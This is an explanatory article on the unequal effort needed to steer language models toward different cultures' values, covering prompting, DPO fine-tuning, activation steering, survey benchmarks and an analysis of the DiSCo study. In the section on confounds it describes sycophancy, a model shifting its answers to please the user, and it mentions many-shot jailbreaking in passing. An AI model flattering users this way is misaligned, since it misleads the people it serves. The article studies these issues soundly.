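# Unequal effort needed to steer AI models toward different cultures' values

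## How language models are steered toward a set of values

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. People ask them for advice about marriage, religion, work and politics, including on questions that facts alone can't settle. On such questions, a model tends to lean one way unless its instructions or training move it. Steering means moving a model's answers toward a chosen set of values. The effort this takes and the quality of the result both vary with the values chosen.

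An early example appears in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers asked one of the company's models whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model chose "Depends on the situation" and added that an AI system does not make moral judgments. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it chose "Morally unacceptable" and cited Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values. The added phrase changed the answer without any change to the model. A user who writes "I am from Russia." before the question gives a similar cue but less instruction about how to use it.

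### Where the default position comes from

A model's default position is the set of answers it gives when the prompt specifies nothing about culture, politics or the user. These answers usually vary. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) shows this variation with everyday questions about food, family and leisure. Each question has four options, each ordinary in a different culture and none of them wrong, so the share of choices that goes to each culture describes the model's default. A prompt that names no country still contains cues, however, because the language of the question hints at who is asking.

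A model's default values come from two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web pages, books and other documents. The resulting base model reproduces patterns in that text, including the opinions people expressed in it. A viewpoint that appears often, in many contexts, influences the model's predictions more than one that appears rarely.

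In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They usually start with example conversations, then use preference training, in which people or other models compare two answers and mark the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the best-known version, developers train a separate "reward model" to imitate the raters' judgments, then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high scores. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such ratings inevitably reflect the raters' cultural background. The model in the Russian example was pretrained mostly on English data, and its human feedback came mainly from North Americans. Anthropic also trained it on a short list of written principles, some of which encouraged perspectives from outside the United States.

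How much each stage contributes is less clear. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found that the political stances of most base models already correspond to those in their training documents. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through post-training and attribute most of the change in expressed values to the example conversations rather than to the preference stage. These accounts may both be right, since Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training. Datasets for the later stages also concentrate on subjects such as mathematics and code and hold less material about particular cultures, according to *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026).

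### Steering with words

The easiest way to move a model away from its default values is to change the prompt. In cultural prompting, the prompt names a country or culture so that the model answers from that perspective. The name can enter the prompt in several ways, and Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) distinguish three of them in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*.

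A prompt can state the user's country, as in "I am from India." *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) adds this sentence to personal dilemmas. In one, a family is already planning the user's wedding to a suitable person for whom the user feels nothing, and the user asks what to do. The added sentence leaves open whether the answer should change, because it does not ask for advice specific to India.

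A prompt can instead give the model a role: "Answer as if you are from India." In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) put a similar line, "You are a citizen of X.", before survey questions such as how happy the respondent is on a scale from 1 to 4. Or the prompt can have the model predict an answer as an outside observer: "How do you think someone from India would answer?" The Russian example uses similar wording.

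For factual questions, the three framings should make no difference. Wedgwood and colleagues give the example of whether a 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive. The answer is the same whether the model is talking to her, playing her or describing her. Questions of value are harder, because changing moral advice to fit the user's nationality could show respect for local norms or presume that the user shares them. A request for a prediction avoids this difficulty because the user is asking what other people think.

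Writing in another language is a weaker cue, as it identifies a community of speakers but does not indicate that their views matter to the answer. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese for the colour of a pumpkin, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had the knowledge but did not use it when language was the only cue. Language can also be ambiguous, since Spanish could point to Mexico, Argentina or Colombia, whose survey responses may differ.

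Steering a model with prompts can take more effort than writing a single line. Arora and colleagues first add the user's location, then a sentence saying that the user wants a locally appropriate and familiar choice. A longer prompt can include sample answers from members of the group, which give the model a pattern to continue. Eren and colleagues use software to choose the wording. It tries many instructions and keeps those that bring the model's answers closest to a country's survey results.

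### Steering by changing the model

Fine-tuning is additional training that changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so the effect persists even when the prompt doesn't mention a culture. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with the responses they want and adjust the parameters to make those responses more likely. For example, a developer could steer a model toward Egyptian opinion by training it on survey questions paired with Egyptian respondents' answers, in the same proportions as in the survey.

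Preference pairs supply a contrast instead of a model answer. Each pair holds one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. For a question on whether a country should stop immigration, the chosen response might defend open borders and the rejected one might call for closing them; swapping the labels would steer the model the other way. A widely used method for learning from such pairs is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which does without the separate reward model. For each response y, it computes

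s(y) = log [ probability of y under the model in training ÷ probability of y under a frozen copy ]

where the frozen copy is the model as it stood before this stage. Training then reduces the loss

loss = −log σ( β × [ s(chosen) − s(rejected) ] )

in which σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model stays to its frozen copy. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It follows that the pair teaches only what differs between its two halves. If both responses take the same stance on immigration and one is merely better written, DPO mostly teaches better writing. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance the "value gap" of a pair.

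Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the parameters alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Veselovsky and colleagues run the same questions with and without a cultural cue, for instance with and without a line stating that the user lives in Turkey. They record the activations at the last token of each prompt, average them within each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference, v, is a direction that separates "Turkish context" from "no context". While the model writes its answer, they add this direction to the activations h at a chosen layer:

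new h = h + α × v

The multiplier α sets the strength of the intervention. To find a suitable layer, researchers copy activations from one run into another and check where the copy changes the answer. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) describes a related method that uses sparse autoencoders to break activations down into separate, more interpretable features, then strengthens the features that respond to a given culture.

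These methods require different kinds of effort: words in a prompt, training examples, or intervention strength. Steering cost, the least effort that brings a model within a stated distance of a target, is therefore awkward to compare across methods, and formal measures of it have to specify the method first.

### Three forms of pluralism

Steering serves pluralistic alignment, the wider aim of building systems that can represent people with different values instead of one averaged preference. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

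An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. Here it would set out the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for keeping things as they are. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Someone must still decide which answers fall inside the window, and a careless choice can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one.

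Steerable pluralism is the aim that a model can faithfully reflect any of a range of perspectives on request. The perspective may be a culture, a political philosophy or a single value. For example, a model told to put access for people with limited mobility first should reason consistently from that priority when discussing car-free streets. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow. Steering also risks stereotyping, particularly when a broad label such as a nationality stands in for people who disagree among themselves.

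Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a given population does. If 50% of residents favour broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model gives those answers in those proportions when asked repeatedly. This suits simulated surveys, but someone must decide which population to match, and the model reproduces harmful opinions as often as that population holds them.

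Unequal steering effort matters mainly for steerable pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of views without being asked, and a distributionally pluralistic one needs to match only the population its developers chose. A steerable model is supposed to reflect the perspective of anyone who asks. If a one-line prompt is enough for one group but another needs thousands of training examples, the model is steerable largely in name only for the second group's members. Sorensen and colleagues go further, arguing that a model so heavily aligned to one perspective that it cannot reflect others is of no use to populations who do not share it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that cultural alignment is already a popular application of steerable pluralism. In practice the forms overlap, because many experiments steer a model toward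 a country and then compare its answers with the distribution of answers among people there.

### Surveys and tests as yardsticks

To check a steered model, researchers need a target, usually the recorded answers of real people. These most often come from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in many countries over several rounds, the seventh from 2017 to 2022. Respondents say, for example, whether they agree that employers should favour a country's own people over immigrants when jobs are scarce, and they answer questions about God, divorce, obedience in children and trust in institutions. Wedgwood and colleagues construct a target by weighting one country's respondents to represent its population and computing the share who chose each option, leaving out those who gave no substantive answer.

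The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map summarizes part of this material using ten questions, on matters such as happiness, trust in other people, national pride and willingness to sign a petition. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the two combinations of answers that best capture how respondents differ, and these form the map's axes. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and participation. The other runs from traditional values, which stress religion and authority, to secular ones. The map places each country at the average of its respondents. Eren and colleagues give a model the same ten questions, convert its answers with the same formula and plot it among the countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) questions whether such a short questionnaire in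 English can locate a model's values.

Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and 2,203 from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in the United States. OpinionQA, an earlier and narrower dataset, uses Pew polls of Americans, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of groups inside one country, such as Democrats and Republicans or the old and the young.

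For political positions, many researchers use the Political Compass, an online test in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements. It gives one score from economic left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. Unlike the surveys, it has no representative sample of any population, so it can show that a model has moved to the right but not whether the model now resembles right-wing voters. Ceron and colleagues instead use statements from European voting advice websites, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week, and sort them by policy issue.

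### Distance between two sets of answers

A model can be compared with a population on a survey question by comparing the percentage of answers that each gives to every option. Suppose that residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent across three options on car-free streets, while a model's answers split 70, 20 and 10 percent. The gaps are 20, 10 and 10 percentage points. Half their sum is 20 points, or 0.2, which is called the total variation distance. It means that a fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match the residents' distribution. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

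Total variation ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" and one that always answers "strongly disagree" are both at distance 1. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. On a five-point scale with a total length of 1, the first model is at distance 0.25 and the second is at 1. Wedgwood and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation for the rest.

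Durmus and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance. They measure how much each distribution diverges from the midpoint between the two, average the two results and take the square root. For the car-free streets, the distance is about 0.18 with base-2 logarithms. On the cultural map, distance is a straight line between the model's point and the country's. Because each point condenses ten answers into two coordinates, a model can share a country's point while giving rather different answers.

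The way researchers collect the model's answers also affects the result. Durmus and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to each option, Ceron and colleagues ask each question many times, and Wedgwood and colleagues record a single answer per prompt. A single answer can never match a divided population. Even the best choice has a total variation distance of 0.5 from the 50–30–20 split.

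A model can also be close to a whole population's answers but far from those of the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two percentages still predicts 50% overall, so its distance from the whole population is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

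## What steering cost means and how it is measured

A distance between two sets of answers describes a model at a single moment. Steering also involves a starting point and an amount of effort, so "how steerable the model is" can mean several different quantities, and which population the model appears to serve better can depend on which quantity is used.

Suppose a survey yields a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means personal choice should always come before family duty. With no cultural cue, a model scores 70. Population A averages 80 and population B averages 20. A one-line prompt naming the population moves the model's score to 78 for A and 40 for B.

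### Movement and fidelity

Write D(x, y) for the distance between two positions, M₀ for the model's default position, M(e) for its position after an amount of effort e, and T for the target. Then:

displacement = D(M₀, M(e))

remaining distance = D(M(e), T)

gain = D(M₀, T) − D(M(e), T)

share of the gap closed = gain ÷ D(M₀, T)

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Default position | 70 | 70 |
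| Target | 80 | 20 |
| Position after one line | 78 | 40 |
| Displacement | 8 | 30 |
| Remaining distance | 2 | 20 |
| Gain | 8 | 30 |
| Share of the gap closed | 80% | 60% |

Displacement is far larger for B, but steering toward A closes more of the gap and leaves the model's answers closer to their target. A researcher who reported only displacement would call the model more steerable toward B, even though its answers are still 20 points from B's average.

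The gain formula, from Wu and Bodhwani, subtracts the distance to the human target after steering from the distance before it. Gain equals displacement in the table only because the model moved straight toward each target and stopped short of it. If the prompt for A had moved the model from 70 to 90, displacement would have been 20 but gain would have been zero, because both positions are 10 points from the target of 80. Wu and Bodhwani consider steering faithful only if the answers agree with independent evidence about the people concerned. They also expect the result to hold when the prompt is reworded, and the answers to change little on questions where groups barely differ.

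The share of the gap closed puts near and far targets on one scale, but it becomes erratic when the model's default is already close to the target. If target A is at 80, a model that starts at 79 and moves to 81 has closed none of the gap. If it moves to 82 instead, the share is −100%, even though the model is only two points from the target.

Many published measures of steerability track how far a model's score moves, without comparing it to a human target. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) define "steering gain" as the score after steering minus the score before. They asked ten models to answer as a person who holds or rejects a given value, either strongly or slightly. Conformity scores hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism scores were easy to raise but hard to lower, and security scores were so high by default that they had little room to rise.

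*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares a model's answers under a prompt that favours government power with its answers under one that favours individual rights. The gap was wide for Gemma 3 27B in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering in some languages. A wide gap shows that instructions have an effect, but neither set of answers corresponds to the opinions of any population. Political audits involve the same choice between measuring how far answers move (displacement) and how close they come to a target (proximity). Comparisons of countries use related measures, such as Signal Lift and Prior Stickiness.

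### From an effort curve to a cost

One line of prompt gives one point on a curve. Suppose that the researchers keep adding lines about each population:

| Lines of prompt | Position for A | Distance from A | Position for B | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | 78 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 79 | 1 | 33 | 13 |
| 4 | 80 | 0 | 29 | 9 |
| 8 | 80 | 0 | 27 | 7 |
| 16 | 80 | 0 | 27 | 7 |

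Two more definitions follow from such a curve, where ε is the tolerance, the distance from the target that counts as close enough:

steering cost at tolerance ε = the smallest e for which D(M(e), T) ≤ ε

reachability limit = the smallest value of D(M(e), T) at any e

At a tolerance of 10 points, A needs no lines, because the default is already close enough, and B needs four. At a tolerance of 5, A needs one line. B's reachability limit is 7, so no amount of prompting brings it within 5 points and its steering cost is infinite. A steering cost without a stated tolerance therefore means little. The tolerance also has a sensible lower bound, because survey results are estimates. If B's true average could lie anywhere between 17 and 23, a tolerance of one point mostly tests sampling noise.

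A steering cost is "infinite" only for a particular method, since prompts may stop at 27 while fine-tuning reaches 20. Activation steering has limits too. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tested three small open models on 300 two-option dilemmas about family, work and law, and placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Once the steering vector's multiplier reached about 0.5 to 0.6, raising it further barely moved the models and reduced the quality of their text.

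A flat stretch in a curve does not prove that the next prompt would fail too. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, borrow from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems, to put a number on this doubt. They divide the scale into N bins, draw prompts at random from some chosen source and record where the model's replies land. The number of samples m has to satisfy

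m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) ÷ log(1 − p) )

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample has covered every bin that such prompts reach with probability p or more. With 20 bins of five points each, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of 597. If no sample comes within five points of B, researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such prompts would reach B's bin. The guarantee applies only to prompts from the same source, and a rare, unusually good prompt could still succeed.

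### Steerability indices

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, drew effort curves for six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. They used an Anthropic dataset of persona statements, short sentences that express a trait or viewpoint, such as agreeableness or political liberalism, or its opposite. They put k of these statements into the system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) as principles to follow. They then asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait, yes or no. The answers give a profile, an estimate of how likely the model is to display the trait.

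The index for steering upward is

γ⁺ = [ W(base, top) − W(steered, top) ] ÷ W(top, bottom)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, "base" is the profile without steering, and "top" and "bottom" are the profiles of a model that gives every answer for or against the trait. The downward index swaps the two extremes in the numerator. W(base, top) is the steering capacity, the room the model has left to move upward.

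If each position in the running example is a single point, the indices are (30 − 22) ÷ 100 = 0.08 for A and (70 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.30 for B. The indices measure how far a model shifts from its baseline toward an extreme and don't use the averages of 80 and 20, so a prompt that overshot A and moved the model to 100 would raise the upward index to 0.30.

Miehling and colleagues point out that a model can be held back by a baseline that is already near one end of the range or by resistance to moving even where there is room. The index does not separate these causes because it divides by the full range. A model that starts at 95 cannot score above 0.05 when steered upward, even if a single statement takes it to 100. Dividing by capacity, the room left to move, would instead give 8 ÷ 30, or 27%, for A and 30 ÷ 70, or 43%, for B.

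Results varied by trait, direction and model. With one steering statement, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 when steered toward a trait and 0.56 when steered away from it. Its figures for political traits were 0.17 and 0.50. IBM's Granite 7B moved by an average of only 0.05 and 0.16. Most models moved further away from traits than toward them, but the index alone cannot separate resistance to steering from a difference in how much room the models had to move in each direction. All six models are now old, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for describing current systems.

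More statements generally moved a model further, and the curves for more capable models rose higher and levelled off sooner. Some curves reversed as statements were added, most clearly for Phi-3 medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest that defences against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour, may also dampen ordinary steering. Because curves can reverse, the reachability limit should be defined by the closest point on the curve rather than the last.

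### Missing the target and changing something else

A single scale hides off-target effects. The example might include a second score, for trust in strangers, on which the model starts at 50 and B also averages 50. Steering toward B should not change this score, but the prompt might move the model from (70, 50) to (40, 65). The model would then be still 20 points short of B's average on family duty and 15 points away from it on trust, for a straight-line error of √(20² + 15²) = 25.

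Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, split this error into two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ requested movement

unrequested change = error at right angles to it ÷ actual movement

Miscalibration here is the share of the gap that remains on the first scale, 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40. The model moved about 33.5 points in all, so unrequested change is 15 ÷ 33.5, or about 0.45.

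Chang and colleagues measured miscalibration and unrequested change separately in text rewriting, using fixed rules to calculate reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The larger model came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 in the 70B version. Unrequested change remained high, at 0.718 even in Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models. When the researchers asked that model for a harder text, it also made the text more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when they asked it to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when they asked for opposite directions.

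Extra effort reduced some kinds of error more than others. Detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but did little to reduce side effects. Picking the best of several attempts reduced both, but doubling the attempts cut the median error by at most 0.031 each time. Reinforcement learning on a simpler version of the task with two properties lowered the mean error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.300 to 0.119, while unrequested change rose from 0.147 to 0.160. Before training, the model copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids all side effects but makes no progress.

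Dang and colleagues found similar coupling between values, although rewriting is a very different task from expressing moral opinions. When they steered models along one axis of the cultural map, the models also moved an average of 0.72 to 0.81 times as far along the other. Some of this extra movement may be correct, because the two axes are correlated among real countries (r = 0.47), so a population that differs from the default on one usually differs on the other. Researchers can tell whether the extra movement is an error only if the target specifies a position on both axes.

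### Default bias, missing knowledge, sycophancy and refusal

Four other problems can look like a high steering cost or hide one.

Default bias is a model's distance from the target before any steering. In the study by Dang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B started 2.45 units from India on the cultural map and Qwen3 4B started 3.59 units away. A detailed prompt and a steering vector reduced Llama's distance to 1.86, closing 24% of the gap, and Qwen's to 0.63, closing 82%. Llama is the better choice for Indian users who use the model without steering, and Qwen for a developer who can steer it.

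A model may also lack the knowledge that steering is supposed to bring out. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) separate cases where a model cannot produce an output from cases where it can but people cannot get it to. To measure the second kind, they asked people to recreate a model's output by prompting the same model. With image models, raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and the fifth attempt beat the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A smaller study of language models gave similar results.

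One way to test whether a model lacks knowledge of a culture's values is to supply the facts in the prompt. The detailed prompt that Dang and colleagues used comes close to this. It describes a man called Aarav, for whom God is very important and abortion rarely justifiable, and gives the typical Indian answers to all ten questions behind the map. With this prompt Qwen ended 2.40 units from India, compared with 3.48 for a prompt that gave only the country. Ignorance of Indian survey answers cannot explain the remaining 2.40, because the prompt contained them. The model might still have failed to see what those answers imply for a dispute at work. But the steering vector, which the researchers derived from scenarios that mention no country, closed most of the remaining distance, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall.

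Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Suppose a user from B says their own view is 60. A sycophantic model moves toward 60, while one that follows the national label moves toward 20. The two are harder to tell apart when the user mentions only where they are from, because a shift toward 20 could be an attempt to apply local norms or a guess at what will please the user. Asking for a prediction also helps here, because if the model moves just as far when nobody has stated an identity, sycophancy is not needed to explain the shift. A sycophantic model can have a low steering cost for almost any target, including ones the user never meant to choose.

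When a model refuses to answer, there is no position to measure. Dang and colleagues put survey questions directly to Llama, which refused 10% of the time with a one-line prompt and 30% with the detailed one, so more effort produced fewer answers. How researchers treat refusals can decide the result. Suppose a model matches B exactly, at 20, whenever it answers, but refuses 30% of the time. If researchers drop the refusals, the model's distance from B is zero. If they code each refusal as a neutral 50, the average is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29, which is 9 points from B, and the steering cost at a tolerance of 5 points becomes infinite. Dang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by reading the probabilities that the model gives to options A and B. These show which option the model leans toward, but a user who gets a refusal doesn't see them.

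### Why units of effort cannot be added

Each steering method has its own unit of effort, and four examples plus a vector strength of 0.3 do not make 4.3 of anything.

Vector strengths are not comparable across different models, layers or source texts, because strength multiplies a vector whose length depends on all three. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), a paper on an entry in a cultural knowledge competition, reports no simple relation between a model's size and its best strength, and recommends retuning the strength for each model and prompt. In the Indian case above, the best strength was 0.54 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen, although Llama moved much less.

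Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, come closest to a common currency. They gave models up to 128 examples of a persona's answers while also varying the strength of a steering vector. The probability of answering like the persona followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Their model of this behaviour has roughly the form

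log odds = starting value + a × vector strength + b × (number of examples)^c

with c below 1, so that each new example counts for less than the last. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on cases held back from the fit. Examples and vector strength do add up here, but only after conversion by a and b, which researchers have to estimate from experiments on the model and behaviour in question. Even then, equal effort does not buy equal movement. Raising the log odds by 2 takes a probability from 2% to 12% if they start at −4, but from 27% to 73% if they start at −1.

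A developer provides training pairs once and every later conversation benefits, whereas a long prompt takes up space in each conversation and the user often has to write it. Whether unequal effort is unfair depends partly on who does the work, and a single total would not show that.

The cleanest comparison therefore keeps the model, method and tolerance fixed and changes only the target. When steering combines methods, researchers can still rank some steering costs by counting each unit separately. For example, one line of prompt takes less effort than one line plus 500 training pairs. But to rank twenty lines and no training pairs against one line and 500 pairs, researchers must decide how much effort a line represents relative to a training pair.

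## Unequal results across countries

DiSCo measures which cultures' answers a model picks by default and how those choices change as the prompt gives more context, using everyday questions about food, family and leisure. Arora and colleagues, who published it in September 2026, tested six models with 304 questions across 12 cultures. They report that the cultures the models favour by default are also the easiest to steer toward. They also report that prompting makes the inequality worse, but their data support this claim less well than the first.

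### Everyday choices in 12 cultures

The questions come from a larger collection, *BLEnD*, for which Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers in 16 countries and regions about daily life, usually recording answers from five people per question in each place. Arora and colleagues removed the place names and gave each question four answers from four different cultures. One question is what people usually have for breakfast, and the options are eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom). The model does not see the labels in brackets. Every question appears with its options in four different orders, because some models tend to pick a particular letter.

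The researchers then vary the context:

- only the question and its options;
- the user's location, such as West Java;
- the location plus a sentence saying that the user wants a familiar, locally appropriate choice;
- one fact about each option, such as that soy milk is a traditional drink in China, but no location.

With no context, the models strongly favoured British and American options. The table shows each culture's share of the choices, adjusted for how often its options appeared and averaged over the six models. Equal treatment would give every culture a share of 0.083.

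| Culture | Share with no context | Share with facts but no location |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.182 | 0.173 |
| United States | 0.170 | 0.185 |
| China | 0.098 | 0.107 |
| South Korea | 0.097 | 0.085 |
| Spain | 0.091 | 0.089 |
| Indonesia | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| Greece | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| West Java | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Algeria | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| Assam | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| Ethiopia | 0.030 | 0.045 |
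| Northern Nigeria | 0.030 | 0.033 |

These shares add up to 1 across 12 cultures, but each question offers options from only four. Multiplying a share by three therefore gives roughly how often the models pick a culture's option when it is available. This selection rate is about 55% for the UK, 51% for the US and 9% for Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria.

When the prompt names a location, Arora and colleagues count how often the model picks that culture's option and call the result compliance.

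| Model | Location | Location and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 46.7% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.5% | 49.6% |

Without a cue, the average would be 25%, since a model always picks one of four options. Adding the location to the prompt raised it by about 26 percentage points, to 51%, and the extra sentence raised it by about 9 more, to 60%. DeepSeek and Llama concentrated their default choices on the fewest cultures, yet they had the highest compliance. Gemma had the most even defaults and ranked second from last in compliance.

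Compliance also varied widely between cultures. Even with the strongest prompt, the models failed to pick the local option 59% of the time for Northern Nigeria, 52% for Ethiopia and 45% for Assam, a state in north-eastern India. If a developer required the six models to choose the local option at least half the time, they would on average meet this standard for the UK and the US without steering. For Assam, they would need a prompt with both the location and the instruction, and for Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria even that prompt would not be enough.

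### What a wrong choice means

Arora and colleagues call the failure rate under the strongest prompt (one minus compliance) the Prior Stickiness Index, and interpret it as resistance from the model's default. But the index is equally high whether a model can identify porridge as the West Javan breakfast and still selects toast, or cannot identify the breakfast.

Missing knowledge probably explains some of the failures. In 2024, Myung and colleagues asked models short-answer questions that named the place and were in the local language. The average score was 79% for the United States, 21% for Northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. DiSCo is easier because its prompts are in English and list the options. Newer models still have gaps. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the BLEnD questions to more places, and in English GPT-4.1 answered 72% correctly for Australia,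 47% for Sri Lanka and 43% for Morocco. These results do not show how often the models in DiSCo could identify the local option but did not pick it.

The prompts with facts barely changed the overall distribution of choices, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence from the default of at most 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Arora and colleagues conclude that the default is too entrenched for explicit facts to shift. However, these prompts contain no location or request for a particular culture. The fact that people eat eggs in the US and porridge in West Java doesn't indicate which breakfast this user wants, so a model has no reason to abandon its default. DiSCo does not include a prompt with both the facts and a location. Such a prompt would have been more informative, because ignorance could not explain why a model still chose toast for West Java.

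The facts did affect individual choices. When the researchers reordered the facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched cultures at least once on 31% of the items and GPT-5.4 Nano did so on 64%. GPT-5.4 Nano picked the option whose fact came first 42% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. These switches largely cancel out in the averages.

A choice that counts as a failure may also be normal in the target culture. Porridge is a common breakfast in Britain, but a model that picks it for a British user fails the item. Myung and colleagues found the most overlap between answers from Indonesia and West Java, an Indonesian province, then between the US and the UK. DiSCo treats all four as separate cultures. People in the same place also disagree. On average, only 3.16 of five respondents gave the most common answer. Respondents in Northern Nigeria said "I don't know" about 1.9 times per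 question, compared with 0.4 in South Korea. Some of Northern Nigeria's 59% failure rate may therefore come from uncertainty about which answers are typical there.

### Whether prompting widens the gap

To measure inequality, Arora and colleagues compare the four cultures that the models choose most by default (the UK, the US, South Korea and China) with the three they choose least (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam). In every model, the reported gap between the two groups' averages is larger with the strongest prompt (0.151 to 0.189) than with no context (0.097 to 0.122). Arora and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that uses location cues will become more biased toward well-represented cultures.

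The two gaps appear to be on different scales. The first is a difference between default shares, which add up to 1. The 12 compliance rates average 60%, so they add up to about 7.2, and dividing each rate by 7.2 would convert it to a comparable share. The second gap, reported under the strongest prompt, averages 0.17 over the six models. If that were a gap between shares, the compliance rates would differ by 0.17 × 7.2 = 1.2, or 120 percentage points, which is impossible.

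The figure makes sense if it is the difference between the compliance rates themselves. The three least-chosen cultures have an average compliance of 48%, which would put the favoured four at about 65%. Multiplying the default shares by three gives a like-for-like comparison:

| | Four favoured cultures | Three least-chosen cultures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 41% | 11% | 30 points |
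| Location and instruction | 65% | 48% | 17 points |
| Gain | 24 points | 37 points | |
| Share of the distance to 100% closed | 40% | 42% | |

These are estimates from published averages, but they reverse the conclusion. Prompting narrowed the gap between the two groups by almost half and closed about the same share of the distance for each. The least-chosen cultures still ended lower because they started far behind.

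Signal Lift, which is compliance with a location cue minus the default rate, has the same problem. Arora and colleagues describe the lift for the worst-served cultures as near zero in places, but their figures for Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam range from 25 to 41 percentage points, which is a substantial gain from a single line. The UK's lift looks larger, at 44 to 58 points, but the calculation seems to subtract a default share from a compliance rate, and the two are on different scales. If it subtracted the UK's selection rate of about 55%, a lift of 58 points would imply compliance above 100%. With both quantities on the same scale, the UK's lift is only about 8 to 22 points and Ethiopia's is 22 to 35.

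The final results are still unequal. When given a location and an explicit request for something local, the models chose the Northern Nigerian option only 41% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

### Survey answers in 13 settings

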